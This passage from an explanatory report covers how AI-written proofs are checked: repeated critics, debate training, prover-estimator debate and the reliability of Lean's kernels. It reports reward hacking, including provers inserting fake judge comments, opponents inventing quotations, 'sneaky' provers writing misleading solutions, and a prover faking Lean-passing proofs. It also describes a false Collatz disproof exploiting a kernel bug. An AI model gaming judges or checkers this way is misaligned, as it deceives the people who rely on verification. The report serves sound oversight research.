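The simplest way to catch more errors is to run the critic several times and reject the proof if any pass objects. This rule is called pessimistic verification, and it is behind Kong and colleagues' eight passes and DeepSeek's 64 checks. If a critic misses a certain flaw 30% of the time and its passes are independent, eight passes will all miss the flaw with probability 0.3⁸, or about 7 in 100,000.

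That calculation leaves out flaws the critic never sees and correct proofs it rejects by mistake. Suppose the critic is blind to 5% of flaws, misses each of the others 30% of the time, and wrongly rejects a correct proof 2% of the time. With independent passes, the results would be:

| Passes | Visible flaws missed | All flaws missed | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33.5% | 2% |
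| 8 | 0.007% | 5% | 15% |
| 64 | practically none | 5% | 73% |

Increasing the number of checks from one to eight removes nearly all the errors that repetition can remove. Increasing it further to 64 catches almost nothing more and rejects most of the correct proofs. A correct proof has an even chance of surviving 64 checks only if each check rejects it about 1% of the time. Requiring a proof to pass every check therefore suits a very reliable critic, or a prover that can supply many correct versions of the same proof.

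A majority vote protects correct proofs from false alarms but gives up most of the benefit of repeated checks. If each of nine independent passes has a 30% chance of catching a subtle flaw, at least one will catch it 96% of the time, but a majority will catch it only 10% of the time, which is worse than a single pass. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang et al., 2025) compared majority voting on olympiad proofs with pessimistic verification, which rejects a proof if any pass finds an error. Majority voting made almost no difference, while pessimistic verification kept improving with more passes.

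They also found that the extra passes work better in a "progressive" method, where the critic checks the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops at the first error it reports. They tried this with GPT-5 mini on IMO-GradingBench, counting only proofs with full marks as correct. Up to seven such checks raised the share of wrong proofs rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 85%.

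The method also improved Gemini 3 Pro's score on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the model revised its proofs in response to the checks. It scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with progressive checks, which cost about a quarter less than the repeated checks. Six problems are too few to measure the gain precisely.

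Some of the proofs that pessimistic verification seems to reject wrongly may contain real errors. Huang and colleagues reread 70 rejections that the benchmark counted as mistakes. Of GPT-5's 20, nine pointed to a critical error that the human graders had missed, nine to a minor slip, and two to no real error. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Pessimism therefore does much less harm with a strong critic than with a weak one. But the team concentrated on rejections, so its review could only make the method look better.

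### Errors that every pass repeats

In practice, a critic's repeated passes are far from independent. One pass of Kong and colleagues' critic rejected 77.0% of wrong proofs and accepted 81.4% of correct ones. Eight independent passes at those rates would reject practically every wrong proof and accept only 19% of correct ones. The eight actual passes rejected 85.0% of wrong proofs and accepted 79.4% of correct ones.

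The eight passes mostly give the same verdicts. This saves correct proofs from rejection, but it also lets about two thirds of the wrong proofs that a typical pass missed get past all eight. That fraction is rough because the test had only 94 proofs, but the gap between 85% and nearly 100% is too large to be chance.

Adding a critic from another company helps only if it catches flaws that the first one misses. If two critics each miss 20% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. Researchers could measure the overlap by giving both critics the same wrong proofs and comparing the share that both accept with that 4%.

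The available evidence is less direct and not encouraging. The 2026 olympiad jury and NVIDIA's own critics overrated the same two proofs, and Claude and GPT models both missed the mistake in the Manin constant paper. These cases suggest that model families make some of the same mistakes, but they don't show how many.

Repeated checks during training catch the wrong proofs that a critic would accept by chance, so the wrong proofs that still earn a reward mostly have flaws that the critic cannot detect on any check. If a prover ever produces such flaws, training can still lead it to produce them more often.

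### Adding an opponent

Debate splits the critic's job between two models. An opponent looks for errors and argues that the proof is wrong, and a judge decides after reading the proof and the objections. The judge can be weaker than the opponent and the model that wrote the proof because it only has to follow objections, not find them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models this way in 2018. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that such training made the judge more accurate, using questions about the content of a text.

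In August 2026 Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training a model on another model's scores. The problems were similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and each had a known final answer. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both prover and opponent, with different instructions for each role, and learned from both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team never updated. It could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The prover started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

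For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the prover, the prover earned 0.75 and the opponent earned 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded the prover directly for correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | The judge during training |
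|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell steadily |
| Judge with an opponent | 74.7% | Stayed accurate for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | No judge |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the true answers, but it raised peak accuracy by only about two percentage points. Its effect after the peak matters more. Without an opponent, the judge approved more and more answers while fewer of them were correct, whereas with one, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Developers working on open problems have no true answers with which to check when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps working if they train for too long.

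The transcripts show that, without an opponent, the prover fooled the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Over the same run, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With an opponent, the prover didn't learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

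Tricks like these carry over easily to new problems because the same trick can work on almost any of them. A prover trained on true answers did noticeably better on its training problems than on new ones. When the judge's votes were the reward, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skill is more specific to each question than the judge's weaknesses are.

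Two simpler defences made things worse. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, and the prover learned to exploit this judge faster than the ordinary one. In the other, the prover had to write short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then declined faster.

The result warrants caution. The figures combine four debate runs and three runs without an opponent, but only one run used the true answers. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the prover to write solutions, so some of the delay in reward hacking may come from gentler training.

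The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the argument was valid. Even if the opponent exposed a bad step, the answer might still have been correct. In contrast, one real and serious error is enough to reject a proof. Debate may therefore work better on proofs than it did here, but this experiment did not test that.

### When the opponent fools the judge

An opponent can also win by misleading the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the opponent's objections grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also left the opponent less room to explain a subtle error, which could be a serious problem in research mathematics. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will normally learn to fool the judge unless developers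 restrict them in some way.

Telling the opponent to be honest did not help. Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. It learned to point out steps the prover had skipped, but also to quibble about ambiguous wording. Opponents told only to make the strongest case against the prover ended up behaving the same way.

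The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The opponent began inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the prover had misread the problem. Letting the prover reply made the judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, replies showed no benefit in early tests.

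Kenton and colleagues discuss a less encouraging result from Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a similar design. The prover's accuracy rose, but the opponent increasingly exploited the judge with spurious critiques. The prover could solve most of the problems before training, and Wells and colleagues limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and stronger models, which may explain part of the difference. The two results are compatible, since a prover can improve even while the judge becomes less reliable. But a critic that accepts spurious objections is no use for certifying proofs, because it will reject many correct ones.

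Other experiments also suggest that debate depends on the judge being good enough. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with a single adviser on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate was better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. They also suggest that an opponent from the judge's own model family might miss the same errors as the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, all the models came from the Gemini family.

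Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, tested whether an opponent helps when selecting among many attempts. When they used the judge alone to choose from more programs per problem, up to 20, the judge's approval rose but the chosen programs became less accurate. Adding an opponent removed this effect. The test used only ten programming questions, but the result fits the idea that objections help most when optimization favours answers that the judge overrates.

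### How one challenge can expose a long argument

In theory, debate could let a judge check an argument far too long to read. Suppose a proof has a million steps. The prover states exactly what it has established by the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains an error. They repeat this with the chosen half, then the chosen quarter, and so on. After 20 rounds one step remains, and the judge checks it.

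Debate works very well if the opponent knows where the error is. An opponent who understood the flaw in Kempe's proof could point to the claim that both colour swaps are safe together, then show the judge Heawood's map. The judge would not have to find the flaw or read the rest of the proof. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could settle much harder problems through debate than it could alone. But their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the false claim.

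*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that this assumption caused problems even in debates between people. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with an error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose, for example, that a dishonest prover claims a number of more than 600 digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The prover divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To identify it, the opponent would have to know which range contains a factor, and repeating the challenge on smaller and smaller ranges would eventually factor the number. Nobody knows how to factor such numbers efficiently with ordinary computers.

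Both sides can still know that the number is not prime. Dividing 2^(p−1) by an odd prime p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. Similar tests work quickly on very large numbers. The opponent can therefore be certain that the prover's argument contains an error without being able to point to it.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this exact trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. The arguments in their physics debates were harder to recognise. A dishonest debater would assume one plausible supporting claim after another, each with about an even chance of being true. After enough of these, some were probably false, and together they could support a wrong answer. Neither side knew which ones were false.

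An honest argument can look the same to a judge. In both cases the prover says every step is sound, the opponent says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and the few steps the judge checks are correct. A judge who sides with the prover will let wrong arguments through, but otherwise any long and correct proof can fail because someone says it might contain a mistake.

This situation has arisen by accident in mathematics. Simpson found a counterexample to Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem but could not identify the faulty step in their proof. A judge who insisted on a specific faulty step would have had to side with Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper. In mathematics, the opponent should therefore be free to give a counterexample to the conclusion as well as to attack the argument.

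### What prover–estimator debate proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Instead, the opponent acts as an estimator and assigns probabilities to the prover's supporting claims. The prover, which is rewarded for exposing bad estimates, picks one claim and challenges its estimate as too high or too low. The debate then moves to that claim, and human judgement settles the last claim.

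In the prime number example, the estimator can predict that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each range a 10% chance of being the one that does. These estimates are consistent with the whole argument being false. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a range without one, and the estimate for that range is then wrong by only 0.1. If the prover divides that range into ten more, the next estimate is typically wrong by 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

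Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer all the supporting claims and has a suitable way to divide the argument. They also prove that, for any fixed dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without needing too much more computation than the prover. This second result holds on average over many questions, so it does not guarantee that the method will catch every wrong argument. The estimator's work also grows at least eightfold with each extra claim in a division, so each division has to be small.

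An earlier version of the proof defined a key condition incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

That condition, called stability, is the biggest obstacle to using the method on proofs. An argument is stable if small doubts about its supporting claims cause only small doubt about its conclusion. If each claim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

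Suppose a conclusion rests on what most studies of a question found, and the prover says that two thirds of them support it. If there is actually no majority, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those counted as support, must be wrongly counted, so ρ is 4. An opponent who checks one of the supporting studies at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the false claim. But if the prover says that 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

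An ordinary proof is like the second case, because every step has to be right. With n necessary steps, ρ equals n. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects the number of debates needed. In their version, the opponent can reject an argument for being too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the opponent picks a supporting claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each claim matters. If the prover's original claim is false, one debate with d levels exposes it with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so about ρᵈ repetitions are enough for a good chance of exposing it.

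For the studies, random challenges save many checks. With 99 claims at each of five levels, a full review would take about 9.5 billion checks. If ρ is 4 at every level, roughly a thousand debates give a good chance of exposing a false claim. But if a proof splits into ten necessary parts at each of three levels, ρᵈ is 1,000, which is also the total number of steps, so random challenges are no better than reading the whole proof.

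Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do much better with access only to the judge's answers. Unlike the earlier result, their guarantee holds for each individual question, and an honest opponent can use the same strategy whatever the prover does. They leave open whether debaters could do better by using more than the judge's answers.

The limit matters less when the opponent can recognise the false step, because one good challenge is then enough. For proofs, debate therefore depends heavily on the opponent's skill at finding errors. Stability is easier to achieve with other evidence that a theorem is true. For example, several unrelated proofs can still support the theorem if one of them fails.

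There is little practical evidence for prover–estimator debate so far. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested it on reading-comprehension questions with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main run, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the supporting claims drifted from the original question and the estimator gave probabilities close to one half. Guan and Hou see a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can teach. However, their models may have been too weak, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

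### Updating the critic during training

Kenton and colleagues left their judge unchanged throughout training, but a critic can also be retrained as the prover learns to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small critic to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the critic accepted, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that fooled it. After each round, they retrained the critic on the new solutions.

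The critic became harder to fool. People working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training against a critic can therefore make correct work easier for people to check, but it can also produce wrong work that is more likely to mislead them.

Kenton and colleagues' early tests, like Aggarwal and colleagues' results, support keeping the other models up to date with the prover. Debate with an opponent that did not learn worked no better than having no opponent. When the opponent did learn, the team tested provers against opponents from different stages of training. Opponents got better at beating the same prover for roughly the first quarter of training, and provers got better at beating the same opponent until about 40% of the way through. After that, neither side clearly improved, but they did not cycle back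 through old strategies either.

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that training the critic directly may work better than training an opponent to persuade it. They used the true answers to train one model to judge solutions, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They rewarded another model for convincing a judge of the truth, without training the judge, and that model improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the model to learn much from them, or the model's arguments may have changed them too rarely.

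Retraining the critic requires correct labels for the prover's newest work. Kirchner and colleagues could get them by comparing final answers. Labels for proofs have to come from a person or system that can find the flaws the critic misses, and DeepSeek's automatic labelling could not guarantee that it would find them.

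## How far can formal checking itself be trusted?

Developers can get correct labels for a critic from Lean, at least for formal proofs. When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how strange it looks. This holds only if Lean's logic is free of contradictions and the kernel has no bug that lets an invalid proof through. Even then, the formal statement may not be the one people care about.

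The underlying logic is the least worrying part of formal checking. Most mathematicians take set theory as their foundation, while Lean uses type theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that type theory would therefore imply one in the extended set theory, and mathematicians have worked with set theory for a century without finding a contradiction.

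How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This precaution is sensible because a prover trained on Lean's verdicts learns to write whatever Lean accepts.

### Does the statement say what it should?

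In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions on his blog, Xena, for anyone told that Lean has checked an AI-written proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

For the first question, Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be well-formed to compile. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the error.

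People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone adding the missing condition types a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is less than zero, so the theorem no longer covers any cases, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it.

A correct statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole-number arithmetic, so a mathematician who knows Lean can check the statement in a minute, even though Anthropic's proof has 13 million lines. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. The version that Axiom's system proved is in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines of that library. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, most of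 which Mathlib does not yet have. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so a valid proof is also evidence that the list is defined correctly. If an error in the definition of one sporadic group made it describe some other group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. A valid proof therefore rules out any mistake that leaves a group off the list, but not mistakes that let too much in. If the definition of one infinite family were loose enough to cover every finite group, the theorem would be trivial. A second proof, that everything on the list is a finite simple group, would catch that kind of mistake.

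A conjecture without a proof cannot be tested even in this way. At the time Buzzard was writing, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code on top of Mathlib. The formal theorem can also be a different theorem from the paper's main one. This is the case for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, though OpenAI never said that the code for these results stated the main theorem.

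### Compiling the code and comparing the statements

Anyone may check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by compiling it, but few people have the hardware. Buzzard ran the code on his own machine in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could not vouch for the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

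A Lean file can compile without proving what it appears to prove. Lean lets programmers extend the language, so a file can change what later lines mean. The Lean manual recommends the Comparator tool for any proof that might be malicious. The user supplies a trusted file that contains only the theorem statement. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data, which cannot run code. It then checks that the exported theorem matches the trusted statement and uses only permitted axioms, and has Lean's kernel check the proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, users can also have the tool run nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

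Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement is the right one, so somebody still has to read it, along with every definition it uses that experts have not already checked.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

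On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid because it exploited a soundness bug, which lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something false. A single such bug can be enough to prove any statement.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. This was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Another part of Lean normally rejects such a definition before it reaches the kernel, so a mathematician would not have run into the bug by accident. Comparator gave no protection when it used only Lean's kernel (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

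On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

Nanoda did not have this bug, but a week-old version of it also accepted the disproof because it had an unrelated bug, which the disproof also exploited. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so users with an up-to-date nanoda were safe. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

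A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author, Mario Carneiro, had carried over that part of the design from the official kernel. The false proof therefore needed only one bug to get past both Lean and lean4lean, whereas it needed two separate bugs to get past two independently written kernels.

### More bugs

AI also helped people find other bugs in the kernel. Patrick Hulin had found one with GPT-5.6 Sol a few days before the Collatz disproof, though the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that it did not affect people using Comparator. After the disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught.

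The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five fixes for definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof. Two of the five could let a false proof pass Comparator if the user ran no other kernel. On a later bug, however, Nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel, according to Lean release notes, although the developers believe that lean4lean would not have. Using two kernels is therefore safer than using one, but both can still accept the same false proof.

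Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had found very few such bugs in the years before 2026. This may be partly because nobody had searched as hard as the new models could. Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops it, says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He considers the apparent exceptions to be publicity stunts.

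### Kernels with their own proofs

Breitner thinks the lasting remedy is a kernel that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Lean began shipping one, called con-leche, in October 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can be read as a true description of certain sets. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This also deals with the worry that Lean's own logic might be flawed.

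This is somewhat circular, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. In principle, a bug in the official kernel could have made it accept a faulty proof. But the faulty proof would have to exploit that bug, and other kernels can check the same proof.

The proof also covers only con-leche's code. A computer runs a compiled version, and the compiler could have bugs. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A false proof would probably have to exploit the same fault in both compilers to pass both kernels.

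Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, and a single command checks a proof with all of them. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site where anyone can submit one. Checking is fast enough for ordinary projects. The checker con-leche gets through all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight processor threads. But speed is becoming a problem for the largest AI-written proofs. One project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura warns that the current way of running outside kernels will not work at that size. The proofs that people are least able to read may therefore also be the hardest to check with several kernels.

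### A bet on the next false proof

After the Collatz disproof, two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, publicly bet $256 on whether something similar will fool experts within a year. Max wins if someone publishes an AI-written Lean proof of a significant result, the proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and it still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to find a flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. The loser pays the winner's chosen charity.

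Max argues that AI companies will want to train models on hard problems in Lean because it checks the answers automatically, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Max, who also works in cybersecurity, doubts that anyone can find every weakness in a system as complicated as Lean and the computer it runs on. Max also suggests that some of the bugs OpenAI reported to the Lean developers may have turned up because a model was reward hacking, rather than in a deliberate search.

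Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, agrees with much of this. He expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts will catch the cheating quickly. The code needed to subvert Lean tends to be conspicuous. The exported proof is plain data, so experts can examine it in many ways without it interfering. A trick that gets past the kernel may fail when someone examines the proof another way. For example, anyone who wrote out the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code would get an error message. He worries most about a small trick hidden in a huge proof, since models can now write 100 million lines.

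The evidence so far is mixed. Breitner has not seen a model attack Lean unprompted, but the developers of LongCat-Flash-Prover found that their prover had learned to write fake proofs that passed their Lean-based checks. A wrong statement looks like the easiest way for Max to win. Checking the proof with more kernels would not catch it, and Thomas admits that his analysis barely covers it. The classification depends on 5,600 lines of definitions, which leaves a lot of room for such a mistake.

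Even if Max wins, 48 hours is a short time for a false proof to survive. Kempe's lasted eleven years.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

Many AI-written papers come with both a prose proof and a Lean proof. Lean checks only the Lean proof, though readers may assume it has checked the prose too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why the prose can be wrong even when Lean accepts the Lean proof. A model asked to turn a prose proof into Lean is usually counted as successful if it produces any proof of the theorem that Lean accepts, so it may fix a mistake in the prose or use a different argument.

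One of their examples is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which says that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative on that range. Both statements are false. At x = 0, the first factor is −1 and the product is also −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which cannot be negative when x is at least −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it found the right factorisation and produced a valid proof. Lean's acceptance showed that the claim was true, but the prose proof was still wrong.

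A developer training a critic might label a prose proof correct whenever a model can turn it into Lean code that compiles. The wrong proof about p(x) would then be labeled correct, and the critic would learn to accept it. The better the translator is at repairing proofs, the more often this would happen. LeanPRM's method is less exposed to this problem because the model writes each step in prose and Lean together, though the two versions could still differ.

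Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a major result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and published a paper along with a Lean proof.

One lemma in the paper concerns the equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus (a flat square whose opposite edges are joined), where F is a known function, φ is unknown, and N takes the derivative in one fixed direction. The lemma bounds φ and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its derivatives. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

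The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both write F as a sum of waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. Solving for φ can multiply the size of a wave by about |k|, the distance of k from the centre, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by another |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so what remains is at most about

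|k|ᵐ⁺¹ / |k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/|k|³.

The grid has roughly r points at distance r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over r = 1, 2, 3, ..., which is finite. With m + 3 derivatives, the terms would be 1/r, and their sum grows without limit. The Lean proof uses m + 5 derivatives, more than the sum needs to be finite.

This calculation suggests that the paper's version of the lemma is right, but Lean has checked only the weaker one. The weaker lemma is enough for the final theorem, because the functions involved are infinitely differentiable. But anyone who applied the lemma to a function with only m + 4 derivatives would be relying on the paper's prose alone.

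In another, larger mismatch, the paper and the Lean code bound the same pressure term differently, using different arguments. The Lean bound includes an extra quantity, and Bastounis and colleagues could not recover the paper's bound from it. They accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong, but they say the prose proof still needs the usual peer review.

They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The problem is even harder than deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which is impossible in general. The result covers all possible texts, so it implies little about any one paper. A careful translator can often settle what a particular sentence means, just as people can often tell that a particular program will stop.

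A critic could help here, because comparing a prose lemma with its formal version is easier than checking either proof from scratch. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma with m + 4 derivatives, it found the mismatch in under four minutes. They had told it which lemma to look at, so this doesn't show that it could find such mismatches across a whole paper.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

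The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem at first because it came without a prose version. Torres reports that Alpöge released only Lean code, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could referee it in the usual way, so the Lean and Mathlib communities worked through Buzzard's four questions.

They could answer the first question quickly because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function, written ζ(s), takes a complex number s and returns another. In Mathlib's definition, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no ordinary value there. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before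 the proof appeared, so experts had time to check it and nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's code.

Compiling the 17 million lines, which are spread over 175,187 files, took more effort. Sutherland reports that all the files compiled without errors. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code does not just assume a missing step. For the third question, volunteers wrote a short file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.

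The fourth question was whether the proof exploited a kernel bug. The exported proof was about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in a fraction of that time. The released versions of con-leche and con-ron had given no verdict because they did not yet support one kind of definition in the proof. On five of the files, lean4lean reached its default limit on checking steps, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Neither problem counted against the proof, but both show that a new kernel may not be ready for a proof of this size. By the certification the next day, Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several others had all accepted it.

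On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it the next day in a five-hour run. He could not use Comparator's sandbox on his university's computers, but Sutherland ran the check in a sandbox and got the same result. The rewrite adds little certainty that the hypothesis is true, because the longer proof had already passed. Its main value is that mathematicians have far less code to study.

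Rubinstein is also preparing a version for people to read, with help from several AI models. His draft of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians can be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they won't have a readable proof until somebody proves all thirteen.

### Repairing a kernel and repairing a critic

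When somebody finds a bug in a kernel, the developers can fix it and recheck every saved proof, which takes minutes for Mathlib. Any proof that depended on the bug will fail, and people can then withdraw it and whatever they built on it. The remaining proofs are at least as secure as before. Rechecking will not reveal a wrong statement, but once someone corrects a definition, Lean shows which proofs no longer work.

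A developer can't fix a critic's mistakes by correcting one faulty line of code. Retraining the critic on the proofs that fooled it may fix those cases but change its verdicts on many others. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, extra training made one critic more accurate on ordinary answers but far more likely to accept an answer consisting of a single opening brace. Developers can run the new critic on all the old proofs, but someone still has to determine which critic is right wherever the new and old ones disagree.

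## Who can test a critic once the mathematics is beyond the experts?

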